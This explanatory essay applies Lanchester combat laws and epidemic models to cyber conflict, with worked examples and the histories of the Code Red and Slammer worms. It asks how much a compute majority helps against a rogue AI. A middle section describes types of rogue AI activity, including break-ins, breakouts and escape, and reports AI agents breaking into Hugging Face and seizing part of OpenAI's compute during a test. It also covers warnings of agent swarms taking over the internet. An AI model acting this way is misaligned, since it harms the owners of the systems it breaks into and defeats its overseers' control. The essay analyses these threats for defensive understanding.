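# Lanchester and epidemic models of cyber conflict, and the value of a compute majority against a rogue AI

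## Machines, exploits and the question of numbers

Models of cyber conflict divide computers into two populations, those an attacker controls and those their owners still control, and are used to predict how each grows and shrinks. Such a model should show how large an advantage a majority gives, for example when defenders run nine tenths of the computers and a rogue AI (an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' wishes and outside their control) runs the remaining tenth.

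Lanchester's equations and epidemic equations lead to different conclusions about how much a numerical majority helps. Lanchester's equations, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War, describe two forces that destroy each other. Under his square law, strength grows with the square of numbers, so a nine-to-one advantage in equally effective machines becomes an eighty-one-to-one advantage in strength. Epidemic equations describe an infection that spreads through a population. In these equations, the healthy nine tenths have no fighting strength, and any of them that share the flaw the infection exploits can still be infected. A single infected machine can be enough to start the spread.

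The difference comes from what happens when the two sides meet. In a battle, the larger side can turn many guns on few enemies, so it loses fewer of its own and its lead widens. In an epidemic, each infected machine can infect others, so a large healthy population can sustain the spread. Some modellers combine the two. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (2018), for instance, uses Lanchester's equations for the battle and an epidemic model for the malware that spreads through the forces.

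### One flaw on 1,000 machines

Almanac, an invented shared calendar program, runs on 1,000 office computers. A programming mistake sometimes lets a stranger take control of a machine that runs it. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that can let an attacker in. One of the definitions that NIST, the US standards institute, has collected also covers weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls. That definition is limited to "known" weaknesses, which is awkward because a flaw can exist in a program for years before anyone finds it.

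An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using a particular vulnerability. *Information Security*, a page of Brooklyn College course notes, calls it a tool that misuses the flaw. Finding the flaw and building the tool are separate tasks, and someone may succeed at one and fail at the other. Security people call a flaw in Almanac a zero-day until Almanac's maker learns of it, and they use the same word for an exploit that relies on such a flaw.

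An attacker with such an exploit takes over 40 of the 1,000 machines. These are compromised hosts, computers that the attacker can give orders to; epidemic models call them infected machines. The other 960 are defended machines, which means only that their owners still control them, even though the machines have the same flaw. The maker then learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes it. The patch protects a machine only if someone installs it, and the owners of 700 defended machines do so within a week.

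| | Defended, flaw present | Defended, patched | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the attack | 960 | 0 | 40 |
| A week after the patch | 260 | 700 | 40 |

The patch did not change the last column, because an intruder that is already inside can stay there after the owner closes the way in. To win back those 40 machines, someone also has to notice the intruder and remove it.

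An attacker can take over machines one by one or release a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine with nobody directing it. *Helminthiasis of the Internet*, from the IETF, the internet's technical standards body, describes the 1988 worm. The worm infected only VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations running certain versions of Berkeley Unix, and it kept reaching new sites while administrators were trying to remove it. The restriction to certain systems matters for any count of machines, because a worm can infect only those with a flaw it can use, however many others share the network. Prompt patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines, which is why IEEE, the engineers' professional association, lists it among the defences against worms.

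A botnet is a large set of compromised hosts under one command. The University of Miami's *Glossary of Security Terms* mentions that botnets are used to send spam and viruses and to flood a network with messages. An attacker can build a botnet with or without a worm.

### Reading a rate equation

Both families of models consist of rate equations. A rate equation gives the speed at which a quantity is changing at this moment, worked out from the sizes of things at this moment. Suppose a population of machines loses 2% of its members an hour, and let N be the number left:

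dN/dt = −0.02 N

The left side means "the change in N per hour", and the minus sign means that N is falling. With 1,000 machines, the loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 machines an hour. Once 500 are left, it is 10 an hour. Because the percentage lost each hour stays the same, the number lost shrinks as the population does. After a day about 619 machines remain, compared with 520 if the loss had stayed at 20 an hour. The population halves roughly every 35 hours.

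The models differ mostly in the right-hand side of their equations. In the equation above, the loss depends on the population's own size, as if machines wore out on their own. In the equations behind Lanchester's square law, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. In an epidemic model, the rate of new infections depends on the number of infected machines multiplied by the number of vulnerable ones, because every new infection needs one of each.

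Suppose each compromised Almanac machine contacts one other machine an hour, picked at random, and every contact with a vulnerable machine succeeds. The hourly rate of new infections is then the number of compromised machines multiplied by the fraction of the machines each can contact that are vulnerable. Before the patch, 40 machines are compromised and 960 of the 999 machines each can contact are vulnerable, so the rate is about 38. A week after the patch, with the same 40 compromised but only 260 vulnerable, the rate is about 10. Without a patch, the spread would be fastest when 500 machines were compromised and 500 were vulnerable, at about 250 new infections an hour, and would then slow as the vulnerable machines ran out.

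Picking machines at random assumes that the population is what modellers call well mixed, meaning that any machine can reach any other and is equally likely to reach each one. This assumption keeps the equations short because they use only totals, not a map of the network. But suppose the 1,000 machines sit in ten offices of 100 with no connection between offices, and all 40 compromised hosts are in one of them. The infection can then reach at most 60 more machines, while the well-mixed equation still includes all 960 uncompromised machines as possible targets.

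Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sourbut (2026) argues in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that anything on the internet is in principle open to intruders, and that with enough ingenuity or a little help, intruders sometimes get into even systems meant to be isolated. IEEE treats spread without an internet connection as a primary threat to industrial control systems. Separation probably slows an infection more often than it stops one, but how much it does so varies between networks, and a single well-mixed rate doesn't capture that variation.

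### Rogue AI, compute and copies

The press uses "rogue" more loosely than the definition above. In The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task, which would include an assistant that reorganized the wrong folder. The definition above is close to what a United Nations scientific panel means by "loss of control", which Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

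Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four types: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration as an insider. He counts the first two as having already happened and the other two as hypothetical. His running example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That November, Hindustan Times quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The phrase is imprecise, but if Russell is right, AI agents have already held some share of a company's computing power against its wishes.

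A rogue AI with a tenth of all computers is still hypothetical. According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

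Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures compute (computing capacity) in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* distinguishes the compute a company uses from the compute it owns. In a conflict, what matters is control, since an attacker can command a botnet without owning any of its machines. Compute share therefore means the fraction of the relevant computing power that one side controls. No AI developer comes close to a nine-tenths share. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Defenders with nine tenths of the compute would have to be many separate owners, and a model that represents their compute as a single number assumes that they act together.

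The number of machines can be a poor guide to their computing power, and computing power can be a poor guide to how many AI copies they can run. A botnet of 100,000 home routers has many machines, but none of them could run a leading AI model. Even for a single fleet, the growth rate depends on the measure used. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's capacity measured by electrical power rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Its estimated computing power rose about 17-fold in the same period.

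The number of copies a side can run can diverge even further from its raw compute. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The growth rates differ because an agent working through a long text needs memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. The technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of the capacity to run agents. A side that held every Blackwell chip and nothing else would have as much compute as the rest of the world but could run nearly three times as many copies.

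By the same estimates, one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, can run as many agents as eight of the older H200s. So if defenders had 9,000 H200s and a rogue AI had 1,000 GB300s, the defenders would have a nine-to-one advantage in chips but only a nine-to-eight advantage in copies. These capacities are calculated, and in a check with one model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the defenders' advantage would be smaller in copies than in chips, but the exact ratio is less certain.

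The number of AI agents that can run at once also depends on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model and estimate how many sessions the coming supply of chips could support. Epoch AI estimates 33 to 171 million at once for the most capable models, on memory shipped through 2027. Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion for a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is roughly 11 to 58 times as many agents on the same hardware, though each is presumably less capable.

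Speed also complicates the count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. If anything like that came true, a side with a tenth of the compute would not lack workers.

It is harder to estimate how much work each AI copy does than how many copies there are. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Dividing by the roughly 240,000 tokens that a person thinks through in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person a day gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A conflict model that counts AI copies as troops needs an estimate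 like this one, and the ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 750.

### Three questions about use

Even a perfect count would leave something out, because numbers matter differently depending on what happens to a thing when somebody uses it.

Resources differ in whether many people can use them at once, whether use destroys them, and whether they lose value with time even if nobody uses them. A recipe is what economists call non-rival, because many cooks can follow it at once without any of them having less of it. A match can be lit only once, and milk goes sour even in an unopened carton.

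Whether a resource is used up by use does not determine how long it stays valuable. A match works only once but lasts for years if kept dry. Any number of people can use tomorrow's weather forecast without using it up, but it is worthless once the day has passed.

The answers change what a majority can do. If an asset is used up the first time, like a match, a side that has one can use it only once, however many people it has. If it can be shared and reused, like a recipe, everyone on a side can use it at the same time, so the larger side gets more out of the same asset, at least until it goes out of date. Anyone modelling cyber conflict has to answer all three questions for exploits and again for compromised hosts, and the answers may differ.

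## Lanchester's laws and the assumptions they need

Lanchester's square law appeared in the British journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914, and his book *Aircraft in Warfare* followed in January 1916. Osipov (1915) published the same equations in a Russian military journal, in a paper titled *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*. Almost nothing else is known about Osipov, but his translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, believe he worked without knowing of Lanchester's articles. An American naval officer, J. V. Chase, may have preceded both in a 1902 staff paper that stayed secret until 1972.

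### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that Blue has B units and Red has R, and that every unit can see the enemy and aim at it. A Blue unit destroys b Red units an hour, and a Red unit destroys r Blue units an hour. These two rates are the sides' per-unit effectiveness. Each side's hourly loss is the number of enemies multiplied by what each enemy destroys:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Losses like these, in which the enemy permanently destroys units, are called attrition. If 1,000 Blue units fight 500 Red ones, and both sides have an effectiveness of 0.01, Blue loses about 5 units in the first hour and Red about 10. This weakens Blue's fire by 0.5% and Red's by 2%, so the exchange is slightly better for Blue in the next hour and keeps improving.

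There is a way to find the winner without following the battle hour by hour. Multiply the first equation by bB and the second by rR:

bB dB/dt = −rbRB

rR dR/dt = −rbRB

The right-hand sides are now the same, so the left-hand sides are equal too. And B dB/dt is half the rate at which B² changes, just as R dR/dt is half the rate at which R² changes. Subtracting one line from the other therefore gives

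d/dt (bB² − rR²) = 0

The quantity bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls bB² and rR² the two sides' fighting strengths. Since the difference between them is constant, the side that starts with the greater strength wins any battle fought to the end.

In the example the two sides are equally effective, so b and r cancel. The constant is 1,000² − 500² = 750,000. When Red has no units left, B² equals 750,000, so B is about 866. Blue has lost 134 units and destroyed 500 in about 55 hours.

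To match Blue, Red would need r × 500² to equal b × 1,000², so each Red unit would have to be four times as effective as a Blue one. If Red's units were only twice as effective, both sides would at first lose units at the same rate, but Red has half as many to lose and would run out first, leaving Blue with about 707.

The advantage depends on the larger side fighting all at once. In MacKay's example, Red has half of Blue's numbers and three times its effectiveness. With 1,000 Blue units, Blue's strength is 1,000,000 and Red's is 750,000, so Blue wins. But if Red can fight 500 of the Blue units first and the other 500 afterwards, Red wins both fights and ends with about 289 of its 500 units. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. This is a concern for defenders whose computers belong to many separate owners, because an attacker may be able to deal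 with the owners one at a time.

Squaring also makes it easy to miscount. MacKay criticises the practice of multiplying, say, 20 tanks by a "fighting power" of 30 to get 600 soldiers and then squaring the total, because this squares effectiveness as well as numbers. The same mistake is possible with AI copies. Suppose that 1,000 machines running one copy each fight 500 machines running four copies each, that all copies are equally effective, and that each hit takes out a whole machine. A hit then removes four copies from the smaller fleet but only one from the larger, and the two fleets are evenly matched, with strengths of 4 × 500² and 1,000². Squaring the number of copies would instead make the smaller fleet seem four times as strong (2,000² against 1,000²), which would be right only if the enemy had to remove the copies one by one.

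### Area fire and the linear law

Now suppose that neither side can see the other. Each fires into the area where it believes the enemy to be, as artillery might bombard a wood. A shell is more likely to hit something if the wood is full of soldiers, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

Here b is the fraction of the Red force that one Blue unit destroys in an hour, and r is the same for Red. Multiplying the first equation by b and the second by r again makes the right-hand sides equal, and subtracting gives

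d/dt (bB − rR) = 0

This equation uses the numbers of units rather than their squares, so it is called the linear law. If Blue has 1,000 units and Red has 500 equally effective ones, the constant is 500, and Blue ends with 500 survivors instead of the 866 it would have under the square law. Strictly, Red never reaches zero, because its last few units become harder and harder to hit. Blue fires twice as many shells as Red but also gives Red twice as many targets. These effects cancel, so each side loses one unit for every unit it destroys. A side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the effectiveness to match its opponent.

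Red could also draw level by spreading out. MacKay points out that a side's strength under area fire is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy disperses. If Red's 500 units scatter over twice as much ground, Blue's shells become half as effective and the two sides are even.

Aimed fire can also lead to something close to the linear law. MacKay considers a few very effective units facing a crowd of weaker ones that cannot all fight at once. The few find targets easily at first but find fewer as the crowd thins, so their rate of destruction depends on both sides' numbers. If the few have a large enough advantage under the linear law, they win at least the early stages, even where the square law predicts a clear defeat. A small number of capable attackers among thousands of badly defended computers might be in this position.

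### When only one side can hide

In guerrilla warfare one side can see and the other can't. S. J. Deitchman modelled this case in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). The hidden side aims its fire, and the visible side can only fire into the area where the enemy might be. Let G be the number of hidden units and R the number of visible ones. Each hidden unit destroys b visible units an hour, and each visible unit destroys a fraction a of the hidden force:

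dG/dt = −aGR

dR/dt = −bG

Multiply the first equation by b and the second by aR. Both right-hand sides become −abGR, and since R dR/dt is half the rate of change of R², subtracting gives

d/dt (bG − (a/2)R²) = 0

The visible side wins if (a/2)R² is greater than bG.

So only the visible side's numbers are squared. Extra hidden units add firepower, but they also make it more likely that a random shot hits one of them, which cancels part of the benefit. Extra visible units don't make their side easier to hit, because the hidden side can already see all the targets it needs. The coefficient a is usually very small, because a visible unit has to find its target before it can destroy it, so the formula favours a large visible force less than it seems to.

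Suppose 1,000 visible units fight 100 hidden ones, and any unit that can see its target destroys 0.01 enemies an hour. In the open, the larger side would be 100 times as strong. But if the smaller side can hide in 10,000 possible places, and the larger side fires at these places at random, a is 0.01 divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The visible side's (a/2)R² is then 0.5 and the hidden side's bG is 1, so the hidden side wins with half of its units left.

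To win, the visible side would need more than about 1,414 units. If it instead searched better and narrowed the possible places from 10,000 to 1,000, its strength would rise tenfold, to 5. Getting the same strength from numbers alone would take about 3,160 units. Deitchman concluded that defenders could win with the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas in successful campaigns were extremely difficult to reduce.

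Compromised hosts seem similar to the hidden side in this model. In the Almanac example, the 40 compromised machines look the same from the outside as the other 960. The attacker can try any machine it can reach, while the owners have to work out which ones to clean. If the owners inspect machines at random, they will find an intruder on about one in 25.

The resemblance is limited because finding one guerrilla in a wood tells a soldier little about where the next one is, while a security team that finds one intruder may learn to recognise its traces and can then look for them on every machine at once. In the model, a would then jump from a tiny number to a large one. It would stay small if intruders left different traces on each machine.

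### How well the laws fit real battles

Osipov tested his equations on historical battles and found that an exponent of 3/2 fitted them better than the square law's 2. With that exponent, 1,000 units would beat 500 equally effective ones with about 748 left, and the smaller side's units would need to be 2.8 times as effective to match the larger side.

Iwo Jima is the best-known case in favour of the square law. The United States landed 54,000 troops on the island in February 1945 and added 19,000 within a week, against 21,500 Japanese defenders. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) fitted the square-law equations to the battle, with an extra term for the reinforcements. It estimated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action a day and each American put 0.0106 Japanese out of action, so each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. The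 first American force outnumbered the defenders 2.5 to one. Squared, that is 6.3 to one, only a little more than the five to one it had to overcome, but the reinforcements made the margin much wider.

Engel judged the fit by eye. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) measured it with R², which equals 1 when a model matches the data perfectly. Engel's version of the model had an R² of 0.994 for the daily number of American troops in action. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (Samz, 1972) had already found that revised data for the battle also fitted closely.

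This is weaker support than it looks. The linear law also scored 0.903 in Stymfal's tests, and a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.941. A wide range of in-between models scored above 0.99. No daily figures exist for the Japanese side, so the Japanese data constrain a model only at the start, with 21,500 defenders, and at the end, with roughly none. Stymfal also calculated Japanese effectiveness for each day, using modelled figures for the Japanese force. It varied widely and drifted downwards over the 36 days, although the first 29 days showed no clear trend.

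Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943, has daily records for both armies. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, combined men, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into a single number for each side and compared three sets of data: all combat units, those in contact with the enemy, and those actually fighting. The models he compared fitted best when he counted only the units that were fighting. On those data the order of the laws was different from Iwo Jima:

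| | Iwo Jima, American force size | Kursk, daily losses on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 0.994 | 0.292 |
| Linear law | 0.903 | 0.619 |
| Logarithmic law | 0.941 | 0.538 |

The two columns are not comparable. When a force of 50,000 loses a few hundred men a day, its size over time follows a smooth curve, which a model can fit much more easily than it can predict each day's losses. The order within each column is more informative, though this can also depend on the method. Dinges recounts that two analysts studied the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, and one concluded that the linear law fitted best while the other preferred the logarithmic law.

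Evidence from other battles is inconclusive. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that a square law with constant effectiveness did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Splitting the campaign into three shorter battles gave a better fit. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of many battles, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. At that exponent, a two-to-one advantage in numbers is worth only 1.6 to one.

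MacKay expects the square law to fit battle data poorly, because it assumes constant all-out fighting, which makes careful records hard to keep. Battles with good records are more likely to be a series of small engagements. Iwo Jima came unusually close to the assumptions because, as Stymfal notes, it was a continuous fight to the death with no change of attacker. This suggests that the conditions of a fight determine the exponent, and that an exponent from past battles cannot simply be applied to computers. It is more useful to check whether the law's conditions hold in a cyber conflict.

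### The square law's premises in three kinds of cyber attack

The square law makes five main assumptions. Destroyed units do not return to the fight. Every unit can hit a target from the start. When a target is destroyed, the units firing at it switch to the survivors. Each unit's fire adds to that of the others, so two units do twice the damage of one. Each unit's effectiveness stays constant throughout the fight.

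The equations also assume that both sides are shooting, which is where the square comes from. If Red never fires back, Blue keeps all its units and destroys bB Red units every hour, so doubling Blue's numbers only halves the time it needs to destroy Red. When both sides fire, doubling Blue's numbers also reduces the fire Blue takes, because it destroys Red's units sooner.

Three common kinds of attack meet the five premises to different degrees:

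| Premise | Flooding a server with traffic | Erasing machines | Entering many machines through one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are permanent | No | Partly | No |
| Every unit can hit a target at once | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fire moves to survivors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire adds up | Yes, with a threshold | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Effectiveness is constant | No | No | No |

*Lanchester's Equations and Cyberwarfare* (Markowsky and Markowsky, 2021) discusses the equations' relevance to flooding attacks, in which many machines send a server more traffic than it can handle. Flooding is the most natural candidate of the three because all the attacking machines can send traffic at once, their traffic adds up, and they can turn to another server when the first one fails.

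But the damage is not proportional to the traffic. Suppose a server can answer 100,000 requests a second and each attacking machine sends 150. If 500 machines attack, they send 75,000 requests a second, and ordinary visitors may notice very little. If 1,000 attack, they send 150,000, and many visitors get no answer. The server also recovers once the flood stops, and its owner may learn to filter out the attack traffic, which makes each attacking machine less effective.

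More importantly, the server doesn't destroy the machines flooding it. Twice as many attackers send twice as much traffic, and the square law doesn't apply because it requires return fire. If defenders track down the attacking machines and disconnect them, the fight becomes two-sided, but it then looks more like Deitchman's model than a battle in the open.

Erasing the data on machines comes closer to attrition. An erased machine stops working for its owner, and the attacker can move on to the next one. How long the loss lasts depends mostly on backups. An owner with good backups can restore the machine, perhaps within days, and even an owner without any still has the hardware. Attackers can erase only the machines they have access to, so adding attackers without access doesn't increase the losses.

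The more serious problem is that losses in Lanchester's equations build up gradually, which gives the larger side time to use its numbers. An attacker who controls many machines may be able to erase them all with one order. Suppose that a side with 500 machines erases 800 of its opponent's 1,000 before the opponent can respond. The fight is then 500 against 200, and by the square law the side that started with half as many machines is now about six times as strong. Striking first can therefore matter more than being larger. If one order is enough, a second attacker with the same access does no further damage.

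Lanchester's model of battle fits least well when attackers enter many machines through one flaw. When the owners of 700 of the Almanac machines installed the patch, those machines became safe from that exploit, however many attackers tried it. On a machine that still has the flaw, one attempt may be enough, in which case a second adds nothing. More attackers can work through the list of vulnerable machines faster, but they cannot add machines to it. The exploit's effectiveness also is not constant, because on each machine it drops from nearly certain success to none on the day the owner installs the patch.

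As in an epidemic model, the defended machines do not fight back. Their owners can respond by patching and finding intruders, but how fast they do this depends more on their staff and tools than on how many machines they own.

Finally, an attacker who enters a machine can use it to enter others, so the machine stays in the battle. Lanchester's equations have no term for this, and in them even the winning side can only shrink unless reinforcements arrive from outside.

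## Epidemic models of computer worms

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the best-known epidemic equations in 1927, for human disease. In 1988 William Murray wrote about applying epidemiology to computer viruses. Between 1991 and 1993 Jeffrey Kephart, Steve White and David Chess of IBM adapted epidemic equations to computers and compared them with records of real infections.

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) uses deliberately simple models that treat a machine as either infected or not. Each day an infected machine has some chance of infecting another one, and some chance that somebody notices the infection and cleans it up. If infections happen faster than cleanups, the virus can spread; otherwise it dies out.

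### SI, SIS and SIR

The three standard models are named after the states a machine can pass through. S is the number of susceptible machines (defended machines that have the flaw), I is the number of infected ones, and R is the number that have recovered, which here means patched. N is the total.

In the SI model, nobody ever cleans a machine:

dI/dt = βI × S/N

The infection rate β is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in an hour if all the others were susceptible. S/N is the chance that a machine picked at random is susceptible. The calculation for the 1,000 Almanac machines before the patch used an SI model with β equal to 1, in which the infection eventually reaches every machine.

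The SIS model adds cleaning:

dI/dt = βI × S/N − γI

The cleaning rate γ is the fraction of infected machines that owners clean each hour. Cleaning removes the intruder but not the flaw, so a cleaned machine becomes susceptible again.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. The number of infected machines stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens when S/N = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, with 20% of the machines susceptible and 80% infected. With 1,000 machines, the 800 infected ones infect 80 more each hour, and owners clean 80. Starting from one infected machine, the equation gives about 106 infected after 12 hours and about 759 after a day. White and colleagues simulated 100 machines with the same five-to-one ratio of rates, and the infection rose and levelled off in the same way.

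In the SIR model, owners patch each machine as they clean it, so it can't catch the infection again:

dS/dt = −βI × S/N

dI/dt = βI × S/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

With the same two rates, the number of infected machines peaks at about 478, and the infection then dies out for lack of targets after reaching about 993 of the 1,000. So patching each machine after its infection ends the outbreak but prevents almost no infections.

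Real computers can follow either model. Restarting a computer infected by the Code Red worm of 2001 removed the worm but left the flaw, so the computer could be reinfected, as in SIS. Patching the flaw made the computer immune, as in SIR. Modellers often add states to allow for both outcomes. *Internet malware propagation* (2026), for example, uses a five-state model that includes relapse.

### The reproduction number and the threshold

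If owners clean a tenth of the infected machines each hour, an infection lasts ten hours on average. During those ten hours an infected machine infects 0.5 others an hour, or five in total, as long as nearly all the others are susceptible. This is the reproduction number, usually written R₀:

R₀ = β/γ

The threshold follows from rewriting the equation for I, which is the same in the SIS and SIR models:

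dI/dt = (β × S/N − γ) I

The infection grows only while the bracket is positive, which happens when S/N is greater than γ/β, which equals 1/R₀. Since S/N can't be more than 1, an infection with a reproduction number below 1 shrinks from the start. If R₀ is 5, the infection shrinks once fewer than 20% of the machines are susceptible.

In the Almanac example, 260 of the 1,000 machines were still susceptible a week after the patch. With a reproduction number of 5, each infected machine would infect 5 × 0.26 = 1.3 others, so the infection would grow. If another 61 owners installed the patch, the infection would start to die out, even though 199 machines would still have the flaw.

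For six years the IBM group collected incident reports from a population of several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Thousands of viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than 10% of them had appeared in a real incident in that population, and ten viruses caused two thirds of the incidents in the final year. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this pattern partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. A virus could also fall below the threshold when its environment changed. The Brain virus depended on people starting their PCs from diskettes, and became rare once most PCs had hard disks.

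The simple SIS model explains the viruses that did succeed less well. Even the most common ones infected only a small percentage of computers. For a virus to settle at 1% of machines, the model needs a reproduction number of about 1.01, and it would be a strange coincidence if several viruses were all that close to 1. The IBM group had two better explanations. People mostly shared software within small circles, so a virus spread at a roughly steady pace instead of exponentially and could take years to become widespread. Organisations could also respond as a whole. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) discusses central reporting and response as a way of containing infections.

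News reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would erase data on 6 March 1992, and many people bought anti-virus software and checked their PCs. They found few copies of Michelangelo and about three times as many of another virus, Stoned. Incident reports fell for the next few months and then rose again. The SIS model would predict roughly this pattern after a short burst of cleaning, although White and colleagues describe the later rise as complicated.

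### One infected machine against 999

Under Lanchester's square law, one unit fighting 999 equally effective ones would destroy about a two-thousandth of an enemy unit before it was itself destroyed. In the SIS example, one infected machine among 999 susceptible ones leads to about 800 infected machines.

Part of the difference is that an infection converts a machine from the defenders' side to the attacker's, which changes the gap between the two sides by two. The newly infected machine also starts infecting others. While nearly every machine is still susceptible, S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected machines then grows exponentially, doubling every 1.7 hours at the rates in the example.

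The rest of the difference is in the cleaning term, γI, which doesn't contain the number of defended machines. In these models, 999 healthy machines clean an infected one no faster than 99 would. This assumption may be too pessimistic about defenders with a lot of computing power, but it fits an office in which each owner looks after one machine.

Having more susceptible machines can help the attacker. If a worm contacts internet addresses at random, it finds targets twice as often when twice as many machines have the flaw, so both β and the reproduction number double. A defended majority in which everyone runs the same flawed program is therefore worse off in an epidemic than a smaller one.

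### Code Red and the two-factor model

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft software through a flaw that researchers had found on 18 June 2001. A first version appeared on 13 July but spread poorly because of a programming mistake. A corrected version started spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and stopped at midnight as programmed. Both versions exploited the same flaw, so the infection rate depends on the worm as well as on the flaw.

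Another group fitted an SI model to the outbreak soon afterwards. The model matched the first half of the day well, and the group concluded that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server by about 19:00. In an SI model infected machines stay infected, so the worm's traffic should then have stayed level, but it fell during the last few hours.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added two things to explain this. People were cleaning, patching, filtering and disconnecting machines during the outbreak, and the worm's own traffic was overloading some of the internet's routers. With rates written as above, their model is:

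dS/dt = −β(t) I × S/N − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t) I × S/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μS × J/N

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

R counts machines that people removed after they became infected, and Q counts machines that people protected beforehand. J is the number of machines infected at any point so far, I + R. The equation for Q has the same form as an epidemic because awareness spreads with the worm, and owners of other machines patch faster as it infects more of them. The last equation represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so the infection rate falls to 22% of its starting value when 40% of machines are infected (0.6³ is about 0.22).

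They set N to 1,000,000, β₀ to 0.8, γ to 0.05 and μ to 0.06, which gives an initial reproduction number of 16. In their solution, growth slows once about half of the machines have been infected. The number of currently infected machines then peaks and falls, as the traffic did. By 19:00 only about 60% of the vulnerable servers had been infected.

Two observers recorded Code Red's hourly traffic on two networks, each covering 1/65,536 of all internet addresses. Because the worm picked addresses at random, these samples showed the shape of the whole outbreak. Another research team recorded when each infected machine first appeared and when it stopped sending worm traffic. More than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had stopped before midnight, so removal was too common to leave out of a model.

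The fit is weaker evidence, because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to make the curves match and judged the match by eye. With N at a million, 60% is 600,000 machines, far more than anyone observed, so the model reproduces the shape of the outbreak but not its size. They had no direct measurement of how much congestion slowed the worm, and nobody knew how many servers were vulnerable. If there were only slightly more than 359,000, the earlier group was right that the worm had nearly run out of targets.

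Zou and colleagues concluded that classical epidemic models always overestimate a worm's spread. This seems reasonable for a worm that takes most of a day to spread, because people have time to act.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm spread too fast for defenders to respond. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, in the first minute. Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

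Slammer's spread at first followed the SI model very closely. After about three minutes, its traffic abruptly levelled off because many networks had no capacity left. This is much more direct evidence for congestion than Code Red provided. If the pace of the first minute had continued, Slammer would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds.

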